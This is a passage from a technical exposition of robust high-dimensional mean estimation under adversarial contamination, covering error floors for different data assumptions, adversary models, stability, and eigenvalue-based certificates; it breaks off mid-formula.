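The construction needs a small adjustment if the clean data must have variance exactly 1, as in the class of sub-Gaussian distributions with identity covariance. Cutting off a 5% tail reduces the variance to 0.81. Stretching both distributions by a factor of 1.11 restores it to 1 and moves the means out to −0.121 and +0.121. The adversary now adds the missing tail of a slightly wider Gaussian. Requiring variance 1 therefore raises the lower bound slightly.

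Prasadan and Neykov reach the same order with a different pair of clean distributions. One is a Gaussian. In the other, a share ε/2 of the points sits at a single location, at a distance of order √(log(1/ε)) from the centre. This is about as far out as sub-Gaussian tails allow that much probability. The adversary replaces each of those points with a fresh draw from the Gaussian, so the data look Gaussian in both cases. The adversary here does harm by hiding genuine data, such as a small group of patients who respond unusually strongly to a drug.

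No estimator can achieve error below order ε√(log(1/ε)) on sub-Gaussian data, and the trimmed mean achieves this rate in one dimension. It discards slightly more than a fraction ε of the values at each end and averages the rest. Any outliers that remain lie among the clean points, so they are within a constant multiple of √(log(1/ε)) standard deviations of the mean. For many dimensions, Diakonikolas and Kane combine trimmed means over a net of directions, as they do with medians for Gaussian data. The median would fail here because sub-Gaussian data can be lopsided. For example, if a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations even without contamination.

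### Heavier tails

Suppose now that we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. A clean distribution can put a share ε of its probability at a distance of 1/√ε from the rest, which moves the mean by ε × 1/√ε = √ε. An adversary can move all these points back to the rest, so we can no longer tell from the data whether the distant group existed or which side it was on. This gives a floor of order √ε.

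Suppose 1% of insurance policies lead to a claim of $10,000 and the rest to none. The average cost per policy is $100, with a standard deviation of about $995. Someone who can alter 1% of the records can erase every claim. The average cost then appears to be zero, and the error of $100 is about √0.01, or a tenth, of a standard deviation.

Peng and colleagues turn this into a proof for finite samples. They put only ε/2 of the probability at the distant point, so at least half the time the number of distant points is within the adversary's budget. The adversary can then replace them all, leaving a data set of identical copies of one point, and the mean of the clean distribution is still uncertain by an amount of order √ε.

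Bounds on higher moments fall between these cases. Assume that the average of |v·(X − μ)|ᵏ is at most σᵏ for every direction v of length 1, where k is at least 2. A share ε of the probability can then lie at most σ/ε^(1/k) from the mean in the direction v, because at that distance it contributes σᵏ to the average. Multiplying the share by the distance gives a floor of order σ·ε^(1−1/k). The floor is again of order σ√ε for k = 2 and becomes σ·ε^(3/4) for k = 4. As k increases, the exponent of ε approaches 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove the matching upper bound using resilience.

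Zhu and colleagues cover all these cases with one formula. Let ψ be a convex, increasing function with ψ(0) = 0, and assume that the average of ψ(|v·(X − μ)|/σ) is at most 1 for every direction v. The floor is then of order

σ · ε · ψ⁻¹(1/(2ε)),

for ε up to 0.499. The last factor is the distance, in units of σ, at which a share 2ε of the probability would use up the whole allowance of 1. With ψ(x) = xᵏ the formula gives ε^(1−1/k), and with ψ(x) = e^(x²) − 1 it gives ε√(log(1/ε)). For tails that decay like e^(−x), which are heavier than Gaussian ones, it gives ε·log(1/ε).

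The following table gives each floor for σ = 1, up to a constant factor. This factor differs from row to row, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the floor | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with identity covariance | ε | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.152 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.178 |
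| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.316 |
| None | no finite floor | – | – | – |

Removing outliers before estimation helps less when the clean data has heavy tails. Reducing contamination from 10% to 1% lowers the error floor by a factor of ten for Gaussian data, but only by a factor of about three for data with bounded covariance. Again ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 is achievable with up to 5% outliers if the clean data is Gaussian, but with at most 0.25% if we assume only that its covariance is bounded.

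### Reaching these floors with a finite sample

Choosing the closest permitted distribution does not work directly on a finite sample. The sample points have probability zero under any continuous distribution, so the total variation distance between the sample and that distribution is 1, however large the sample. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a weaker distance that compares only the probabilities of half-spaces, the regions that define a point's depth for the Tukey median. By this measure, a sample of n points in d dimensions typically differs from its source by about √(d/n).

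The weaker distance still controls the mean. Suppose two distributions P and Q are both (ρ, ε)-resilient, and we project them onto the line through their means, with the mean of P on the right. If the probabilities they give to every half-line differ by at most ε, then after we delete the top ε of P and the bottom ε of Q, P's remaining mean is no larger than Q's. By resilience, each deletion moved its distribution's mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart.

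With this method, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to come within a constant factor of the floor. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, this is about 40,000 samples, ignoring constants. For bounded k-th moments, the earlier analysis by Steinhardt and colleagues also required about d^1.5/ε samples, which they suspected was more than necessary. Zhu and colleagues show that when the covariance is the identity, the number needs to grow only slightly faster than d.

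### Why ε√(log(1/ε)) is not the floor for Gaussian data

The information-theoretic limit for estimating the mean of a Gaussian is of order ε, and the median reaches it in one dimension. The figure ε√(log(1/ε)) often appears as this limit, but that is incorrect.

A lower bound for a class of distributions need not hold for a smaller class within it. Gaussian distributions are sub-Gaussian, but the floor of ε√(log(1/ε)) for sub-Gaussian data need not apply to them. Its proof requires two clean distributions that differ only in their tails, such as two truncated Gaussians. Neither is Gaussian, so someone who knows that the clean data are exactly Gaussian can rule both out.

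The efficient algorithms of 2016 have an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) on Gaussian data. Standard filters do no better because they cannot safely remove outliers hidden in the tails. Diakonikolas and colleagues call this error optimal for general sub-Gaussian distributions with identity covariance, but it is not the smallest possible error for Gaussian data.

There is also a computational lower bound of this size for Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart on statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages of chosen functions. When the adversary can both add and remove points, any such algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries to achieve an error of smaller order than ε√(log(1/ε)). This limits a large class of fast algorithms, but the Tukey median, which is slow to compute, still has an error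 of order ε.

Proofs based on resilience also cannot use the exact Gaussian shape, because resilience only restricts how much probability lies in the tails. Under total variation contamination with ε = 0.05, the resilience argument allows deletions of 10%, which move the mean of a standard Gaussian by up to 0.195. The argument guarantees an error of at most twice that, 0.39, which is about three times the median's worst-case error of 0.126.

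### Data that are only roughly Gaussian

No real data set is exactly Gaussian. Whether the Gaussian floor still applies depends on how far the clean data depart from a Gaussian, relative to ε.

Suppose that the clean distribution is sub-Gaussian and lies within total variation distance η of a Gaussian with identity covariance. The contaminated data then lie within ε + η of that Gaussian, and the Tukey median finds its centre with an error of order ε + η if both are small. The mean of the clean data may differ from this centre by another η√(log(1/η)) or so, because two sub-Gaussian distributions at distance η can have means that far apart. In total, the error is of order

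ε + η√(log(1/η)).

If η is much smaller than ε, the error is nearly the same as for Gaussian data. With 5% contamination, the floor is 0.066, and removing the top 1% of the bell curve from the clean data adds an error of 0.027. If η is as large as ε, the full logarithmic factor returns. When ε = 0.05, the truncated Gaussians are within 0.05 of an exact Gaussian, so it is fair to call them "roughly Gaussian".

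A test of normality on the contaminated data cannot show whether the clean data are Gaussian, because in the truncation example the contaminated data are exactly Gaussian. A separate set of trusted clean data can help. If the clean distribution were a full Gaussian, about five of 100 trusted points would lie in its top 5%, and the chance that none would is 0.6%. Smaller departures from a Gaussian take more trusted data to detect.

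Symmetry is often easier to justify than an exact shape, and it is enough to bring the floor back to order ε. Prasadan and Neykov prove this for symmetric sub-Gaussian noise, and they prove the same order for noise whose distribution is known, even if it is lopsided. The known case reduces to the symmetric one by subtracting an independent simulated copy of the noise from each data point. The difference between two independent copies is symmetric, so the adjusted clean points are symmetric around the mean.

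Peng and colleagues extend the result to noise that is symmetric or has a known distribution, assuming only that its variance is finite. Without symmetry, finite-variance data have a floor of order √ε, so symmetry lowers the floor much more here than it does for sub-Gaussian data. The median can still have a large error if a symmetric distribution has little probability near its centre. If the clean values are −1 and +1 with equal probability, slightly more outliers on one side than the other will move the median to that side's value. Adding Gaussian noise to each point before taking the median puts more probability near the centre and makes the error proportional to ε again.

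Slight asymmetry matters most when ε is small. For mildly lopsided data, the mean and median differ by about one sixth of the skewness, in standard deviations, where skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean after scaling the variance to 1. A skewness of 0.4, which is hard to see in a histogram, separates them by about 0.067 standard deviations. This gap is as large as the Gaussian floor at 5% contamination under Huber's model, and five times the floor at 1%.

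For bell-shaped data whose symmetry nobody has checked, ε√(log(1/ε)) is therefore the safer figure. At the contamination levels in the table, it is at most about twice the Gaussian figure. Mistaking heavy-tailed data for sub-Gaussian data is a more serious error because, at 1% contamination, the floor for data with bounded covariance is almost five times the sub-Gaussian floor.

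## Which limits on the adversary lower the floor

The floors so far apply when the adversary can choose any outliers. A real attacker may be more limited. For example, it may never see the data set, or it may only be able to suppress records that other people submit. Some of these restrictions remove the floor entirely, while others do not change it.

### Hiding the sample from the adversary

An adaptive adversary sees the clean sample before choosing its outliers. An oblivious adversary knows the clean distribution but must choose a corrupted distribution before sampling begins. For a Gaussian mean, the floor has the same order against both. An oblivious adversary can still make N(−α, 1) and N(α, 1) look alike, because that attack draws its outliers from a distribution chosen in advance. Some estimators keep the error at order ε even against an adaptive adversary. According to *The Full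 Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, reaching an error r above the floor also takes on the order of d/r² samples in both cases.

Adaptivity can matter for other tasks. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that checks whether the number of heads in a set of coin tosses is divisible by 100. With 10,000 fair tosses, this happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary can bias the coin a little, but the probability stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 tosses.

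The remedy is to collect a much larger sample and run the algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary cannot predict which tosses the algorithm will use, so counting heads no longer helps. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works against adversaries that only add points, and conjectured that it works in general. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it for all the standard types of corruption. To protect an algorithm that uses n points, their theorem requires a sample of order n⁴, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of possible data values. For n = 100, n⁴ is already 100 million, so the theorem is hardly practical to apply directly, although Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling.

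Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the adversary can see the sample. We can estimate how many values a uniform distribution can take by counting repeats in a sample. If there are a million values, 10,000 draws contain about 50 matching pairs. An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample, can delete one member of each pair, or 0.5% of the data, and the sample then looks like one drawn from a billion values. Blanc and Valiant show that with m possible values, roughly √m samples are enough against an oblivious adversary that removes points, but roughly m are needed against an adaptive one.

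Testing whether a Gaussian mean is zero is another such task. To tell a mean of zero from one of length at least r, the number of samples needed against an adaptive adversary is of order

max(√d/r², dε²/r⁴),

up to logarithmic factors. In a million dimensions, with r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about a million. An oblivious adversary requires only about 215,000 by the corresponding formula in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, and clean data about 100,000. The paper suggests secrecy of the training data as a partial defence against poisoning for this reason. But it also gives evidence that fast algorithms need the larger number of samples even against an oblivious adversary, so secrecy would mainly help a defender with unlimited computing time.

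In some problems, adaptivity even creates an error that no amount of data removes. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a class of distributions that can be learned to within a constant multiple of ε if an oblivious adversary adds points, but not if an adaptive one does. This is compatible with Blanc and Valiant's theorem because the data in the example can take infinitely many values. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived.

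For the Gaussian mean, the adversary's knowledge shows up in a finer measure than the error. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, ask how far an adversary can move an estimate from the value it would have had on the clean sample. With 10,000 points, changing a single one moves the median by something like 0.0001, whereas the usual error bound only guarantees about 0.01. They prove that any estimator with the best possible error on clean data, √(d/n), has a sensitivity of at least order

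ε + √(εd/n).

The second term appears even without an attack, when a random fraction ε of the points is redrawn from the clean distribution. An accurate estimate has to depend on its sample, so it changes when points are redrawn. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, redrawing 5% of them moves the sample mean by about 0.03. The sample mean's error has no ε term under such redrawing, but every accurate estimator's error has one against an adaptive adversary.

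The adversary needs little information to produce the ε term. If the number of outliers is at most of order √n, it can pick points at random and shift them all by a small amount c. The result is nearly indistinguishable from a sample in which every point has moved by εc. An accurate estimator must move its estimate by about εc in the second case, so it does the same in the first, where the true mean has not changed. For larger numbers of outliers, the proof uses an adversary that looks at each point without comparing it with the others.

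### An attacker that does not know the clean distribution

An oblivious adversary still knows which distribution the clean data come from. Beatson, Wang and Liu, in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, study an attacker that knows only the family that distribution belongs to. In their "mimic attack", the attacker draws its poison from another member of that family, and the defender does not know which. For ε above one quarter, this reduces the effective sample size from n to about n(1 − 2ε)²/ε. At ε = 0.4, 10,000 samples have an effective size of about 1,000. The resulting lower bound on the error still goes to zero as n grows.

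The floor can remain even if the attacker does not know the clean distribution. If the attacker knows only that the clean data come from either N(−α, 1) or N(α, 1), it can toss a coin to choose between the two sets of outliers in the original attack, and half the time it will pick the set that makes the data ambiguous. The defender's knowledge matters more, because a defender that knows ε and the exact distribution of the outliers can subtract their share from the density of the data to recover the clean density.

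### Outliers with the same noise as clean data

The defender can succeed while knowing much less than the exact distribution of the outliers. In mean-shift contamination, a clean point is μ plus random noise, and an outlier is z plus the same kind of noise, where the adversary may choose a different z for each outlier. For example, a few thermometer readings in a set may come from the wrong room. The testing problem of Kotekal and Gao, in which the error can go to zero, is also of this type.

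The adversary must choose z without seeing the noise. Otherwise it could choose z to cancel the noise and put the point anywhere, which would restore the floor under Huber contamination. The lower floor therefore depends on hiding the sample from the adversary, although doing so doesn't change the order of the floor when the outliers are unrestricted.

Without noise, finding μ would be easy, because more than half the points would equal μ exactly. The noise blurs the distribution of the points, but with unlimited data one can undo a blur of known shape. The Huber attack is no longer possible because the distribution of its outliers lies on one side of zero and has a sharp edge there, which Gaussian blurring would smooth out.

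Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, work out which kinds of noise allow this. Their tool is the characteristic function φ(ω), the average of e^(2πiωx) over a distribution, which measures how much structure the distribution has at frequency ω. Adding independent noise multiplies characteristic functions:

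φ_data(ω) = φ_noise(ω) · φ_centres(ω),

where the centres are μ for clean points and z for outliers. One can estimate the left side from the sample and divide by φ_noise. Without outliers the result would be e^(2πiωμ), and outliers change it by at most 2ε.

To reject a candidate mean that is wrong by r, we need a frequency ω at which e^(2πiωμ) and e^(2πiω(μ+r)) differ by more than the outliers could explain. This requires ωr to be at least about ε away from every whole number, so ω must be at least about ε/r, which is higher for smaller errors. If φ_noise has size δ at the frequency we use, dividing by it magnifies the sampling error by 1/δ, so we need about 1/δ² samples. In d dimensions the number is about d/δ², and the paper proves that some power of 1/δ is necessary even in one dimension.

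The table gives the resulting sample sizes for an error of r, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Laplace noise has a sharp peak and tails that decay like e^(−|x|).

| Noise | Samples that are enough | Samples needed in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d·e^(O(ε²/r²)) | e^(Ω(ε²/r²)) |
| Laplace | dε²/r⁴ | (ε/r)^(1/2) |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/r (one dimension) | (ε/r)^(1/6) |

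The symbols O and Ω in the exponents omit constant factors. The two columns differ widely for Laplace and uniform noise, but both grow only like powers of 1/r, whereas for Gaussian noise they grow exponentially. Halving r multiplies the sufficient number for Laplace noise by 16, while for Gaussian noise it raises the exponential factor to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The error with Gaussian noise therefore falls only like ε/√(log n).

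The difference comes from smoothness. Corners and edges in a density keep its characteristic function fairly large at high frequencies, and a Gaussian has neither. Some noise is so smooth that its characteristic function is exactly zero beyond a certain frequency. For example, noise with density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², a central hump with ripples on both sides, has a characteristic function that vanishes for |ω| ≥ 1. This rules out errors below roughly ε, even though all outliers are shifted copies of clean data.

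The general method checks an exponentially large grid of candidates. For Gaussian noise, *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of samples and the dimension. It starts from a rough estimate of the mean and gives points far from it exponentially small weight, so that distant outliers cannot dominate. It then computes the second moments of the weighted data and keeps only the directions in which they are large, which contain almost all of the remaining error in the rough estimate. Repeating this reduces the dimension to about 1/r², which is small enough for an exhaustive search. The algorithm needs roughly d/r² + 2^(O(1/r²)) samples, which is close to the best possible.

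### An adversary that can only hide values

In a survey, some people may decline to state their income because it is high. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of this problem in which the adversary controls a random fraction ε of the data points. The adversary may hide any of these points after seeing their values, but it cannot alter them or add new ones. Each value therefore remains visible with probability at least 1 − ε.

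An adversary that controls a random 5% of the points is much weaker than one that can remove any 5% of the sample. For a standard Gaussian, removing the largest 5% of the points moves the mean by 0.109. If the weaker adversary hides the points it controls that lie above the mean, the average of the visible points moves by only about 0.02, and a better estimator can correct even that shift given enough data.

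For Gaussian data with known variance σ² in every direction, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee is of order

σε / √(log(1 + ε²n/d)).

This form holds when ε is below, say, one half and the confidence level is fixed. For ε closer to 1, log(1/(1 − ε)) replaces the ε in the numerator, and ε²/(1 − ε) replaces the ε² inside the logarithm. For a higher confidence level 1 − δ, d + log(1/δ) replaces d.

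When n is well below d/ε², the logarithm is close to ε²n/d and the formula reduces to σ√(d/n), the usual sampling error, so the hidden values add almost no error. Once n passes d/ε², the error falls extremely slowly. The next table shows this for d = 100, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, ignoring constants.

| Samples | Error with clean data | Error with hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.028 |
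| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.012 |

In theory the error falls to zero as the sample grows, but so slowly that halving the error at a million samples takes about 18 billion samples. At any realistic sample size, the error therefore effectively has a floor above zero.

The rate is slow because only points far out in the tails are informative. Consider two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by 0.01. At a distance x from their midpoint, one density is e^(0.01x) times the other. The adversary can disguise any ratio up to 1/0.95 by hiding values, so only points more than about 5.1 from the midpoint help distinguish the two Gaussians. Only about one point in 3.5 million lies that far out. Halving the difference in means doubles this distance, and points that far out are vastly rarer. This argument assumes that the clean data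 are exactly Gaussian five or more standard deviations from the mean, which is hard to justify for real data.

Fast algorithms need even more samples. For a fixed ε, reaching an error of r takes roughly d·e^(1/r²) samples in principle, but Verchand and colleagues show that several broad classes of fast algorithms need roughly d^(1/r²). With d = 100 and r = 0.5, these expressions give about 5,500 and 100 million samples. Both expressions omit constants in their exponents, so the figures only illustrate how large the gap can be.

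### What the defender has to know about the poison

The results on shifted or hidden data help a defender only if the defender knows that the adversary is restricted in this way, and the defender cannot check this from the data. Suppose the defender assumes mean-shift contamination, but the adversary can replace 5% of the points. The adversary can then turn N(0.125, 1) into exactly N(0, 1), so the estimate converges to 0, and more data makes the defender more confident in a value that is wrong by 0.125. An estimator designed for hidden values makes the same mistake.

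Evidence that the adversary is limited has to come from how the data were collected. Mean-shift contamination is plausible if an attacker can choose what an instrument measures but the instrument adds its own noise afterwards. The defender must also know the distribution of that noise or have samples of it. The missing-data model fits if contributors sign their records and an untrusted intermediary handles a random 5% of them, because the intermediary can then drop records but not forge them. An intermediary that handles all the records and drops the top 5% would violate the model. The defender cannot create the right conditions by adding noise to the data it receives, because two cases that produce the same data remain indistinguishable after any further processing.

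Most methods also need an upper bound on ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* shows that, for some pairs of distributions, a tiny relative increase in ε means a test needs many times more samples to tell them apart. A test designed for an ε slightly smaller than the true one can fail completely, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1, as they would for a coin toss. The 2025 algorithm for Gaussian data with mean-shift contamination avoids this problem because it works for any ε up to 0.49 without being given its value.

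## How the variance limits the error in the mean

The Tukey median is accurate for Gaussian data but too slow to compute in high dimensions. Efficient estimators instead detect the extra variance that outliers create when they line up in one direction. A computer can find the direction of largest variance quickly, even in thousands of dimensions.

### From a shift in the mean to extra variance

Suppose that a fraction ε of the points are outliers, and that they move the mean by δ in some direction. Since they are only a fraction ε of the data, they must lie δ/ε away in that direction on average. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the outliers add at least about

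ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along that direction. With ε = 0.05, a shift of one standard deviation requires outliers about 20 standard deviations away, which add about 20 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 requires them to be only 2 away, and they add about 0.2. The fewer outliers there are, the more conspicuous they have to be. With ε = 0.01, the same shift of 0.1 adds about 1.

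A large variance does not show that the mean is wrong, even though a normal variance is evidence that it is accurate. If half the outliers lie 20 units to the left and half 20 units to the right, they increase the variance just as much but leave the mean where it was.

The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call the enlarged eigenvalue a "spectral signature" of the outliers. To find the top eigenvector, one can start with a random vector and multiply it repeatedly by the covariance matrix, which stretches it most in the direction of largest variance. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that an approximate answer takes about log d multiplications. Each takes on the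 order of nd operations, because one can work from the data points without writing out the matrix.

### Stability

An adversary that replaces points also chooses which clean points to delete, so it can lower the variance of the remaining clean points below the 1 assumed so far. Deleting the most extreme 5% of a standard Gaussian, half at each end, lowers its variance from 1 to 0.76. Outliers can then add 0.24 before the variance looks unusual.

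Stability limits the effect of such deletions. Let δ be at least ε. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ if two conditions hold for every direction v of length 1 and every subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

1. The average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ.
2. The average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

The first condition is essentially resilience, measured from the true mean. The second limits the variance in a similar way. It lets the variance deviate by up to δ²/ε, the amount that outliers add when they shift the mean by δ, so deletions can hide a shift of about δ but not a much larger one.

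Resilience alone is enough to estimate the mean to within order δ if computing time is unlimited. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the textbook chapter after *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, notes that the known fast methods guarantee only δ/√ε from resilience alone, which is ten times larger at ε = 0.01. Researchers believe that no fast method can reach order δ under the same assumption. According to *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020), every known algorithm for this problem uses stability or a variant of it.

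A Gaussian with identity covariance is (0.05, 0.11)-stable in any number of dimensions. Deleting 5% of it moves the mean by at most 0.109, which is within the limit of 0.11, and changes the variance by at most 0.241, which is within the limit of 0.11²/0.05 = 0.242.

### How stable clean data are

For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which is how far the mean shifts when an ε fraction of the data is cut from one tail. The deleted points lie at a distance of order √(log(1/ε)) from the mean, so removing them changes the variance by about ε times the square of that distance, or ε·log(1/ε), which equals δ²/ε.

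A sample must have this property in every direction at once. With enough points, the share of the sample in every half-space is close to its true probability. Deleting points can lower that share by at most about ε, and never below zero, which limits the change in the mean and the variance. About d/ε² points are enough. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues give the slightly smaller figure d/(ε²·log(1/ε)), at which the ordinary sampling error √(d/n) equals δ.

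If the covariance is only known to be at most the identity, the variance is at most 1 in every direction. In this case δ is of order √ε, because a fraction ε of the points can lie about 1/√ε from the mean. This makes δ²/ε a constant, so the second condition only requires the variance to stay below a constant. About d/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, this is 2,000 samples, compared with 40,000 for sub-Gaussian data. The heavy-tailed case needs fewer samples only because the target error is larger.

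When the data are heavy-tailed, the whole sample can fail to be stable, as Diakonikolas and Kane show in their textbook chapter, although their earlier 2019 survey states that it is stable. Suppose that each of n points in d dimensions lies at the mean with probability 1 − 1/n, and otherwise at a distance of √(dn) in a random direction. The variance is 1 in every direction. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the chance of at least one distant point is 63%, and a single one adds 100 to the sample variance along its direction. The remedy is to set aside the few clean points that lie more than about √(d/ε) from the mean. The remaining points form a stable set, and counting the removed ones as outliers roughly doubles ε at most.

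### The certificate and its proof

Suppose that the clean points form an (ε, δ)-stable set, with ε at most 1/3, and that an adversary replaces a fraction ε of them. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting sample covariance is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean is within order

δ + √(ελ)

of the true mean μ. Such a result is called a certificate because anyone can compute the eigenvalue from the contaminated data, without knowing which points are outliers.

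The proof follows Diakonikolas and Kane, with the constants filled in. Divide the data into the remaining clean points, a share 1 − ε, and the outliers, a share ε. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups, and let v be the direction of the line joining them. The variance of all the data along v is

(1 − ε)·V_clean + ε·V_out + ε(1 − ε)D²,

where V_clean and V_out are the variances within each group along v. The last term comes from the gap between the groups.

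We know that the total is at most 1 + λ and that V_out is at least zero. To bound D, we also need a lower bound on V_clean. By the second stability condition, the remaining clean points have an average squared distance from μ of at least 1 − δ²/ε along v. V_clean measures distances from the group's own mean instead, which lies within δ of μ by the first condition, so it is smaller by at most δ². Hence V_clean is at least 1 − 2δ²/ε, and

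ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ λ + ε + 2δ²/ε ≤ λ + 3δ²/ε.

The last step uses the requirement that δ is at least ε. Since 1 − ε is at least 2/3, dividing by ε(1 − ε) and taking square roots gives

D ≤ 2.2·δ/ε + 1.3·√(λ/ε).

The mean of all the data lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean group's mean to the outliers' mean. The clean group's mean is within δ of μ, again by the first condition. The total error is therefore at most

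δ + εD ≤ 3.2δ + 1.3√(ελ).

The proof uses only the lower half of the second condition, which stops the adversary from deleting extreme clean points to offset the variance its outliers add. The upper half matters for the filter, which removes points when the largest eigenvalue is too large.

In the earlier example with 1% outliers at a distance of 100, λ is about 99 and √(ελ) is about 1, which matches the actual shift. When λ is no larger than about δ²/ε, the error is of order δ. This is the unavoidable error both for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance and for data with bounded covariance. For exactly Gaussian data, the unavoidable error is of order ε, so the certificate is weaker than the best possible guarantee by a factor of √(log(1/ε)). Poisoned points that do not raise the variance can still shift the mean, but only by order δ.

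The certificate also applies to subsets of the data, and to weighted data in which no point has more than 1/(1 − ε) times its equal share of the weight. Any such weighting is within total variation distance 3ε of the clean sample, so the proof works if the clean points are (3ε, δ)-stable. An algorithm can therefore use any such weighting in which no direction has too much variance, without identifying the outliers. At least one exists, because giving all the weight to the remaining clean points works. Kamath describes a slow method that tries every large subset until one passes the test.

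### If the clean covariance is wrong

The second stability condition requires the clean variance to be close to 1 in every direction. If the clean covariance is some other known matrix Σ, multiplying each point by Σ^(-1/2) makes the covariance the identity.

Suppose the true variance along some direction is only 1 − κ. Outliers can then add κ to the variance undetected and shift the mean by about √(εκ). With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, the shift is about 0.07, while cutting off a 1% tail of a Gaussian moves its mean by only 0.027. To keep the extra error at order δ for sub-Gaussian data, one must know the variance in every direction to within order ε·log(1/ε), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.01.

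If we know only an upper bound on the covariance, κ can be close to 1 and the certificate guarantees only an error of order √ε. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) therefore has separate theorems for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance and for data with covariance at most σ²I. For sub-Gaussian data, however, slow methods such as trimmed means over a net of directions still reach order ε√(log(1/ε)) when the covariance is unknown. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) addresses this gap between slow and efficient methods by studying for which broad classes of data an efficient method can improve on √ε. For a class of sub-Gaussian distributions, *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) instead estimates the covariance robustly first and then uses the estimate to rescale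 the data.

If the assumed covariance is too small, by contrast, even clean data fail the test, and a program that deletes points until the variance looks normal will keep deleting inliers. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, found that two filtering methods failed catastrophically when they rescaled the data with a robust estimate of the overall variance, because the estimate was often much too low. They switched to the ordinary sample estimate, which tends to be too high but does less harm.

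A small sample can have the same effect even if the covariance is known exactly. For 500 clean Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is close to (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, while a common threshold, 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. In a test of this size with 10% outliers, Anderson and Phillips measured an error of 13.49 for a filter with that threshold and 2.47 for the plain sample mean. Adding the missing √(d/n) to the threshold reduced the filter's error to 1.07, about the sampling error expected from clean data.

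### If ε is wrong

The certificate's error bound and the threshold for a suspicious eigenvalue both depend on ε. The bound no longer holds if the assumed ε is too low, and it is needlessly loose if the assumed ε is too high. For example, assuming 20% contamination when the true figure is 1% makes ε√(log(1/ε)) about twelve times larger, though the actual error may grow much less. Anderson and Phillips found that the best methods were not very sensitive to the assumed ε as long as it was not below the true value.

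*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to get nearly the same guarantee without knowing ε. The method runs the estimator with a series of decreasing guesses for ε, such as 30%, 27% and 25%, and draws a ball around each result, with radius equal to the error guaranteed for that guess. Every ball for a guess at or above the true ε contains μ, so these balls all share a point. The method finds the smallest guess whose ball shares a point with all the balls for larger guesses, and returns a point common to them all. This point and μ both lie in the ball for the true ε (or the next guess above it), so the distance between them is at most twice that ball's radius.

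Not knowing ε thus multiplies the error bound by about 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method that combines the results in this way can achieve a smaller factor. Finding a point common to many balls can be hard, so they also give a version that only compares the results in pairs, with a factor of 3. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives the same factor of 3 for an estimator that repeatedly reweights points.

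These methods give an accurate estimate but do not reveal how accurate it is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study regions that contain a Gaussian mean with a chosen probability under Huber contamination, when ε is unknown but at most 5%. The smallest possible diameter is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

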